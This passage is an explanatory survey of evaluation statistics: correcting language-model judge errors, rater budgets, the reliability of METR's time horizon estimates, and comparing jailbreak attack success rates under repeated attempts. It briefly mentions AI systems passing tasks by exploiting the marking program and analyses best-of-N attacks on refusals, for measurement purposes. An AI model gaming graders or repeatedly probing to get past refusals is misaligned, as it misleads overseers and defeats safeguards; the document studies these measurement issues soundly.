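Chen and colleagues proved that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. With the weak judge, PPI++ gives the judge almost no weight and does about as well as the human labels alone. With the better judge, the raw score has the smallest total error, but only because the model's accuracy of 70% is close to 67%, where the judge's errors cancel. For a model with 50% accuracy, the raw score would be 5 points too high.

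Unlike PPI, Rogan-Gladen can use calibration answers from a different model, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Suppose the labels come from a model with 50% accuracy, which the judge overrates by 5 points, and we use them to evaluate the 70% model, which the judge scores at 69%. PPI would subtract 5 points and report 64%, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 70%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason.

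The gain from adding a judge is limited. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be as informative as the combined data:

m/(1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here N is the total number of judged answers and ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. In the example ρ² is 0.48, so the 200 human labels give as precise an estimate as 334 would without the judge. Having the judge mark an unlimited number of answers would raise that figure only to about 385. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and advises against using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2.

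Some language model judges do not reduce the number of human ratings an evaluation needs. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), judges predicted how workers would rate responses to occupational tasks. Combining these predictions with some of the workers' ratings gave nearly unbiased estimates, but they typically varied at least as much as estimates from those ratings alone, and their intervals were wider at every budget tested.

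### When the judge errs differently on two models

If a judge has the same error rates for two models, the expected gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by J, the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for incorrect ones. When J is positive, the gap shrinks but keeps its sign. Different error rates can reverse it. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from each. If it accepts 20% of A's incorrect answers but 40% of B's, perhaps because B is from the same model family as the judge, the expected scores are 69% for A and 72.5% for B.

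Applying A's error rates to both models makes the mistake worse. A's corrected score is 70%, but B's is (0.725 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 75%, so B's false lead grows from 3.5 to 5 points. Correcting B with its own error rates gives the true 65%.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists known sources of such differences, including the position and length of an answer and the family of the model that wrote it. High agreement with people does not rule them out. Arawjo demonstrates this by averaging six language models' scores for 860 student essays on four topics. On a sample of essays, the judges' agreement with human raters was "substantial" by the usual standard (a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points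 on a five-point scale. A PPI correction with 30 human-graded essays per topic removed the false finding.

### The MMLU-Pro case

Fiedler tested the corrections on questions from MMLU-Pro, which have known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each small model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set.

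The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as a developer might when testing a new model after labelling an old one's answers. The separate corrections used labels for both models, which doubles the labelling. The table shows the estimates of Gemma 3's lead, in points with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
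| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers were useless for correcting Gemma's score. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because the judge graded the reasoning, and a model can reason poorly and still choose the right option. In that case the judge and the answer key measured different things, which is a problem of construct validity.

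The judge's family did not predict the direction of the error. Gemma 4 also underrated Gemma 3, scoring it 11.5 points behind when it was actually 4.8 points ahead.

In biology, PPI++ estimated the correct sign but overestimated the lead by about 9 points. Fiedler calls these estimates upward-biased. However, an unlucky calibration sample may explain the overestimate, because the study used a single random split and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels when the judge is this weak. In mathematics, law and engineering, all 12 PPI++ intervals contained the true gap.

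A difference in J between the two models suggests that a shared correction may be inaccurate, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that it is safe. In mathematics the difference was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction nearly doubled the error. Raw scores can also give nearly the right gap by luck. Mistral Large overrated both models on law questions by similar amounts, so the gap between their raw scores was 2.5 points when the true gap was 2.6.

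In Fiedler's simulations, the true gap between the two models was 5 points, and J was 0.3 for one of them. When J was 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased and had lower coverage than the raw scores. PPI++ with separate labels kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

### The choice of judge and prompt

Even a carefully calibrated result describes one judge with one prompt. Messing counts the judge, like the prompt, as a source of error. With N answers and M judges, the variance of an average score includes

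σ²_answer/N + σ²_judge/M + σ²_answer×judge/(NM)

where the last term arises because judges disagree about particular answers. For a claim about what judges in general would say, the middle term is noise that only more judges can reduce.

Messing measured these terms on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges and 141 answers from four models. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers made up another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt on its own made up less than 0.5%, but its effect varied between judges, which added 12.4%. This is one of the two applications in which the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the intervals should have been roughly two to three times as wide.

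Using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error on AILuminate by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the error only slightly further. These projections are rough because three judges are too few to show reliably how much judges vary in general.

Messing tested three judges with five prompts each on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000, because it narrowed around that judge's own average. Messing used the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt as the "true" value, so the result concerns consistency between judges, not accuracy.

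When the judges rated answers on a five-point scale, averaging raised their agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

Relying on one judge also gives developers more to gain from testing variants privately and picking the best. Messing projects that picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add 10 rating points with a typical number of human votes, 41 points with a single judge and prompt in place of the voters, and 7 points with the average of all 15 combinations of judge and prompt.

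### How many human raters

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. If people mislabel 10% of answers at random, the judge with 80% specificity will appear to have a specificity of 66%, and the corrected score of the 70% model will converge to 66%, the share of its answers that the human raters accept.

Raters may also simply disagree on subjective questions. If 60% of people consider a comment toxic, the majority of a random panel of three raters will consider it non-toxic 35% of the time, and the majority of a panel of five will do so 32% of the time. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item.

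They fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings. Model A's answers followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B's had noise mixed in. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that showed A to be significantly better. Their measures included accuracy against the majority vote and *total variation*, which compares the shares of raters who chose each label. The table gives the smallest sufficient number of ratings they tried and the number of raters per item that worked best with that total.

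| Ratings | Majority vote: budget | Raters per item | Total variation: budget | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For the majority vote, one or two raters per item were best in four of the five cases, because a fixed budget then covers more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. Measuring the range of opinion required many more raters. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), a summary for Google, Korn and Welty say that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. This fits the results for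 total variation but not those for the majority vote.

The largest numbers of raters per item are impractical. A budget of 1,000 ratings covers about eight comments at 120 raters per comment, and a budget of 250 covers one tweet at 240 raters. So few items were enough because the simulator made model B worse on every item. Real models have different strengths, so comparing them takes many more items. Pandita and colleagues did not test their designs on newly collected ratings.

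The simulator also treated every rating as independent, although most raters label many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real ratings instead. In the toxicity data, the same raters had labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for this raised the budget needed for the majority vote from 500 to 2,500. Several ratings from one person, like several questions about one passage, add less information than the same number of independent ones.

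### The calibration data to publish

Many results graded by a language model come with only a single rate of agreement between the model and people, which is not enough to estimate the error in the model's scores. Suppose people accept 140 of 200 answers, so the true share is 70%, and the judge agrees with them on 174 answers, or 87%. If all 26 mistakes are wrong acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate is 83%. If all are wrong rejections, it is 57%.

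Four counts for each model settle this: how many correct answers the judge accepted and rejected, and how many incorrect ones. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, they would be 126, 14, 12 and 48. Readers can calculate J, either correction and its standard error from these counts, the raw score and the number of judged answers. To trust the result, they also need to know:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and how much the score changes with other judges and prompts;
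- how the evaluators chose the answers for human grading, ideally at random and separately for each model;
- whether anyone used those answers to tune the judge, which would make its errors look smaller than they are;
- how many people graded each answer, how often they disagreed, and how the evaluators combined their grades.

A developer who reports a comparison should give J for each model with a confidence interval. If J is close to zero for one model, as it was for Gemma 3 in biology, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

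## METR's time horizon estimates

The best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, which is estimated by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of tasks, with length measured by how long people take to finish them. A system with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the system itself works.

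METR charts these horizons against the models' release dates. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies compete for the longest horizon, and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) adds that the chart helped start calls to slow AI development, including from US senator Bernie Sanders.

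The largest source of error in a time horizon estimate is sampling noise from the choice of tasks. The human completion times and the shape of the fitted curve introduce bias, which adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove.

### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The version that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from one second of human work to about 30 hours. METR turns them into a horizon in five steps:

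1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it lacks enough valid times and uses an expert's estimate instead.
2. Each AI system attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then look for passes that the system got by exploiting the marking program.
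3. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. A bootstrap gives the 95% interval.

The curve is logistic:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. METR chooses the h and β that maximise

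Σ w[S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

where S is the system's success rate on a task and w is 1/√(number of tasks in the family). A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four single tasks.

The bootstrap draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, all with replacement. It recomputes the weights and refits the curve each time. Because the tasks change between draws, the interval applies to the wider population of such tasks and not only to these 228. The bootstrap treats the human completion times as exact and the logistic curve as correct.

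Repeated attempts reduce only the prediction noise, which is small. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that the attempts in 83% of sets either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if attempts were independent and success depended only on the system and how long the task takes a human.

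### The 80% horizon

METR also publishes the length of task at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so log 4 = β(log h − log t), and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, which are close to the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1 it would be 3 hours.

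The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. Thomas Kwa of METR explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, January 2026) that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom independently, so a system that improves on hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. He considers 99% horizons impossible to estimate without almost perfect marking and about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could exceed 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

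### The choice of tasks

On METR's original suite of about 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Intervals for earlier systems extended about a factor of two in each direction.

The intervals widen for strong systems because the suite has few tasks that they usually fail. With a slope of 0.6, a system with an 8-hour horizon would complete 44% of 12-hour tasks, and one with a 16-hour horizon would complete 54%. Detecting that 10-point difference takes many tasks of that length. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, so it is extrapolated from the curve.

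Time horizon estimates can depend heavily on a few tasks. Alexander Barry's note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks whose statements and solutions are public. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that fall came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. On three of them Opus 4.6 passed every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half. Leaked solutions could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation problems. All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so removing the public tasks also removes all the optimisation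 problems, and the comparison cannot separate contamination from skill. Barry thinks it mainly illustrates how noisy an estimate is when it is based on so few long tasks.

### A penalty on the slope and failures on easy tasks

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on β². Statisticians use such penalties, known as *regularisation*, to stabilise estimates, but this one was a mistake. It made the curves too flat by pulling every slope towards zero.

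A flat curve inflates the horizon of a strong system because most of the system's data lie on the upper part of the curve. A curve that passes through 80% at 1.2 hours reaches 50% at 12 hours if its slope is 0.6, but at 8.6 hours if its slope is 0.7. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. For weak systems, the penalty had tended to make the horizon too short. The bootstrap could not reveal this bias, because every refit included the same penalty.

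The logistic shape causes a similar bias. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve predicted 99.9% success, but by only 3.9 if it predicted 98%. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve, which raises the estimated 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

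The December 2025 critique *How to game the METR plot* asked how much the time horizon estimates depend on the logistic assumption. Barry found that, across reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. He also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems predicted them best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information.

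### Errors in the human times

METR's timings are noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempt times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. He models the errors as multiplicative, with a standard deviation of 0.78 on the natural log scale for one attempt. Averaging four successful attempts would halve this to 0.39 and put 80% of the averages within a factor of about 1.6.

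Errors in task times bias the horizon even if overestimates are as likely as underestimates. The longest recorded times tend to be too high, much as the top rating among 27 variants on Chatbot Arena tends to be partly luck. Some tasks recorded as 16 hours therefore take less time, and a system that completes them appears to have a longer horizon than it does. Timing each task more often would correct this, but adding tasks with equally noisy times would not.

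To gauge the size of the bias, Barry used a method called *SIMEX*, short for "simulate and extrapolate". He added further random errors to the human times, refitted the curve on 200 altered datasets for each amount of noise, and measured how the horizon changed. If λ is the added error variance as a multiple of the variance already present, he assumes that

H(λ) = H × e^(bλ)

where H is the original horizon and b is estimated from the simulations. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate for times without errors. For Opus 4.6, doubling the error variance raised the horizon by about 57% on the fitted trend, so removing the errors lowers it by 36%. Individual simulations with doubled variance ranged from no change to an increase of 150%, and Barry cannot rule out a correction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

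The table gives his results for Opus 4.6. Figures marked "about" are worked out from the percentage changes he reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11h 59m | about 1h 10m |
| All attempts under 15 minutes passed | 9h | over 2h |
| One slope for all systems | about 8h 20m | about 1h 36m |
| Timing errors removed by SIMEX | 7h 38m | 1h 16m |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | about 51m |
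| Private tasks only, timing errors removed | 5h 20m | 1h 1m |

All these 50% horizons fall within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, but mainly because it is so wide.

METR's treatment of failed human attempts probably biases the horizons downward. If someone gives up after five hours, the task may take longer than five hours, but METR averages only the times of successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa defends leaving failures out, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

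Other choices affect all the estimated task lengths. Using the ordinary average of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would make the estimates about 25% longer. Timing top engineers would make them shorter, because they would work faster than METR's contractors. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

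### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method is a form of item response model that measures difficulty in human working time. Like the mixed models that NIST used, an ordinary item response model estimates ability and difficulty together, but its units have no meaning outside the test. METR can instead report ability in minutes or hours. This makes sense only if human time predicts difficulty for AI systems, and METR's curve also assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles.

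Nguyen and Fithian tested this second assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their starting point is the logistic curve with a shared slope that had done best in Barry's comparison. Their first model replaces the logarithm of human time with a *spline*, a flexible curve that the data are free to bend, as long as it never falls:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·f(log₂ t)

Each system has its own ability a, while b and the spline f are common to all of them. The second model gives each task its own difficulty:

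difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

It also accounts for similar results across repeated attempts at a task. A system's 50% horizon is the time t at which f(log₂ t) equals a/b.

The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. So on average, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI system than a 2-minute one.

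To check for overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Both of their models scored better on average than the straight line under all 12 combinations of four scoring rules and three task weightings. The improvement came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period, and several of those systems' horizon estimates changed substantially. All three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the new models do little to correct the most recent estimates.

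They do undermine the idea that every doubling of the horizon represents the same amount of progress. Suppose going from 2 to 30 minutes, almost four doublings, adds only as much difficulty as one doubling elsewhere. A system with a 2-minute horizon would then need the same amount of improvement to reach 30 minutes as it would later need to go from 30 minutes to an hour. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

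They also compared METR's published horizons for leading systems with the ability scores from their second model. After rescaling, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996), a closer match than between METR's horizons and the second model's own horizons. METR's straight line averages over the flat stretch, so its horizons behave like ability scores expressed in minutes. They may be good measures of ability, but those between 2 and 30 minutes are unreliable as estimates of human working time.

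### Exponential growth

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. This trend is much easier to estimate than any single horizon, because horizons have grown so much. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about 12 hours. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were only 6 hours, the doubling time would be 5.3 months.

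An error that multiplies all human completion times by the same factor does not change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length has a modest effect. For example, if METR's times were correct at one minute but double the true value at 16 hours, the true growth between those points would be 8.9 doublings instead of 9.9, making the doubling time 11% longer. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. He could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, and the result could change if it had.

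METR (2026) reports that the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days when it changed its task suite in January 2026. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both trends use the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Applying the method to another benchmark provides better evidence. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8, which is close to the 4.6 months above. However, its time horizons of 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 38 hours for Opus 4.6 are far above METR's.

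The evidence for exponential growth on tasks of this kind is therefore strong, but it is less certain that the growth has sped up. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in the estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The flat stretch could also make steady progress look like acceleration, because horizons would rise unusually fast as systems passed through it.

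The trend's future course is even more uncertain. Jonas Moss, in a post that Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories. METR replies that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, and that nothing so far points to a slowdown. This supports the exponential as a description of past results, but small differences in the curve's shape can change a forecast greatly. In a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the predicted date of the first AI system that can fully replace human programmers ranges from 2028 to 2050, depending on how much faster than exponentially horizons grow.

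### One model ahead of another

METR largely agrees with critics who say that the data can't distinguish neighbouring models. Kwa writes that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the best one or 20% above it. When people drew strong conclusions from Opus 4.6's result, his colleague David Rein replied in a post quoted by Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

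If the confidence intervals for two models' time horizons each extend a factor of two in both directions and the errors are independent, one horizon must be at least 2.7 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If both intervals are as wide as the one for Opus 4.5, the ratio must be at least about 5.5.

Kwa's one qualification is that models tend to succeed at the same tasks, which makes comparisons somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the required ratios would fall to 2.0 and 3.4. METR's intervals don't reflect this added precision, because METR bootstraps each model separately. Resampling the same tasks for both models and recording the ratio of their horizons would be equivalent to Miller's paired comparison.

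Even with pairing, a lead at the old precision must be a full doubling of the time horizon, or several months of progress, to be significant. METR's data can show that Opus 4.6 is ahead of GPT-4, but they can't rank models that rival companies release within a few weeks of each other. A lead can also depend on the type of task, as the effect of five RE-Bench tasks on Opus 4.6 shows.

### Sixteen hours of work

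In May 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, which many people took as a sign that AI could do two days of a programmer's work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Both points are correct, and METR makes similar ones. It says a horizon does not mean a system can do all the intellectual work a person could do in that time, and it expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, partly because the systems see poorly.

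METR's human times come from contractors who had no earlier knowledge of the code or the project, and an employee with that knowledge would usually finish sooner. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that because the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of human testers is small and biased, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This criticism applies to the length of work a system can do in a real job, but much less to the growth rate, which barely depends on how fast the human testers were.

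Some AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The figure for the shorter tasks was 23% in March. The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A logistic curve through the two October figures, placed at task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

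In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolations of METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too high for work inside AI companies. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long its contractors take, and experts in a field may be up to ten times faster. Part may come from how tasks are selected, because employees choose what to give an agent. Adding tasks to METR's suite would not reduce either part. Naam's title is too harsh on METR, which never offered its horizons as a measure of work inside AI companies, but his figures are a good reason not to use them that way.

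### Beyond the longest tasks

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a warning: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." If a system passes most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so its estimated horizon depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the fitted curve.

Nguyen and Fithian doubt that the straight-line relation between human time and difficulty will hold for longer tasks. It could be flat again between one day and one week, or unusually steep, and a model that assumes a straight line would not detect the change. Kwa raises a more basic problem with horizons of months or years. Most projects of that length involve working with other people, while METR's tasks are all done alone. It is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean replacing an employee who gets regular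 feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

METR has since extended its tests with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the AI systems were weaker at work that called for judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

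Adding longer tasks that strong systems sometimes fail should narrow the intervals around those systems' horizons. Longer tasks are also the hardest to time. When METR estimates a task's length instead of timing people, an error of a factor of four is not unusual, and this makes every horizon in that range more uncertain. Horizons from the new tasks also have a different estimand from the old ones, so a trend that spans both suites requires testing some systems on both. When METR changed suites in January, it had results on both for systems released since 2023.

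## Comparing attack success rates

Developers test a language model's safety partly by sending it harmful requests and trying to get past its refusals. The *attack success rate* is the share of these attempts that succeed. Developers and researchers compare these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works.

Sending more requests reduces the sampling noise in attack success rates, but it doesn't reduce the larger errors, which are biases. These arise when two teams count different things, or when a judge makes different mistakes on different models.

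### What the rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two attack success rates support a claim about safety. It treats each rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability is defined only once the evaluators specify what counts as success, which population of requests they are measuring, and what the attacker may do, including how many attempts are allowed.

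Two attack success rates can be compared only if their estimands are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. Validity requires test requests that represent the intended population and a judge that counts successes correctly. If the estimands are not worth comparing, more data will not help, just as enrolling more patients would not fix a comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

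Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one on the same model. They generated 392 responses to each request with their method, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. They generated only one response per request with the older method. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses will succeed 98% of the time. The 58-point gap is therefore weak evidence of which method is more effective.

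### One percent or 63 percent

The formula for pass@k also applies here. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 1% and N = 100, this is about 63%. A developer who tries each request once would therefore report a rate of about 1%, while one who tries each request 100 times would report about 63% for the same model. Both figures are correct, but the first applies to a user who asks once and the second to an attacker who tries 100 times.

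The result changes if some requests are harder than others. In each row of the table, the average chance of success per attempt is 1%, and the other columns show the share of requests that succeed at least once.

| Requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have a 1% chance | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Chances follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |
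| A tenth have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, the success rate after repeated attempts is highest when all items are equally difficult. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which also makes the plug-in estimate of pass@k too low on average.

The middle row uses a model from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. If the chances follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the expected rate after N attempts is

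1 − Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large N, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). With α = 0.1, ten times as many attempts reduce that share by only about a fifth. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains this slow decline. The chance of continued failure falls exponentially on any single problem, but the average falls only as a power of N if enough problems have success chances close to zero.

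Which of two models looks safer can therefore depend on the number of attempts per request. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding against model A, whatever the request, while against model B it has a 20% chance on a tenth of requests and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per request, A looks safer, with a success rate of 1% compared with 2% for B. With 100 attempts, B looks much safer, with 10% of requests succeeding at least once compared with 63% for A. Feng and colleagues found that the ranking of two attack methods had reversed in a similar way by 15 attempts per request.

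They also tried to predict the rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12.0 points, because this gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts no chance of success in later attempts. Their Beta-based method reduced the error to 1.7 points, but it depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, where the data are least informative.

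Chouldechova and colleagues found that sampling settings can change how much the chance of success varies across requests without changing the average chance. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under many settings. For one model, about 20% of single responses succeeded under most settings. But the share of requests with at least one success rose with the temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

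When attempts depend on each other, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

where p_t is the chance that attempt t succeeds if all the earlier ones failed. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, the later chances are close to zero and 100 attempts reveal little more than one. If the attacker learns from each refusal, the later chances may rise, and the result can exceed 63%. Evaluators can avoid assuming independence by reporting the measured rate at several values of N.

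### What counts as a success

Judges can make equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, but the judge's labels give 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% for the second model. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference, because it correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each model.

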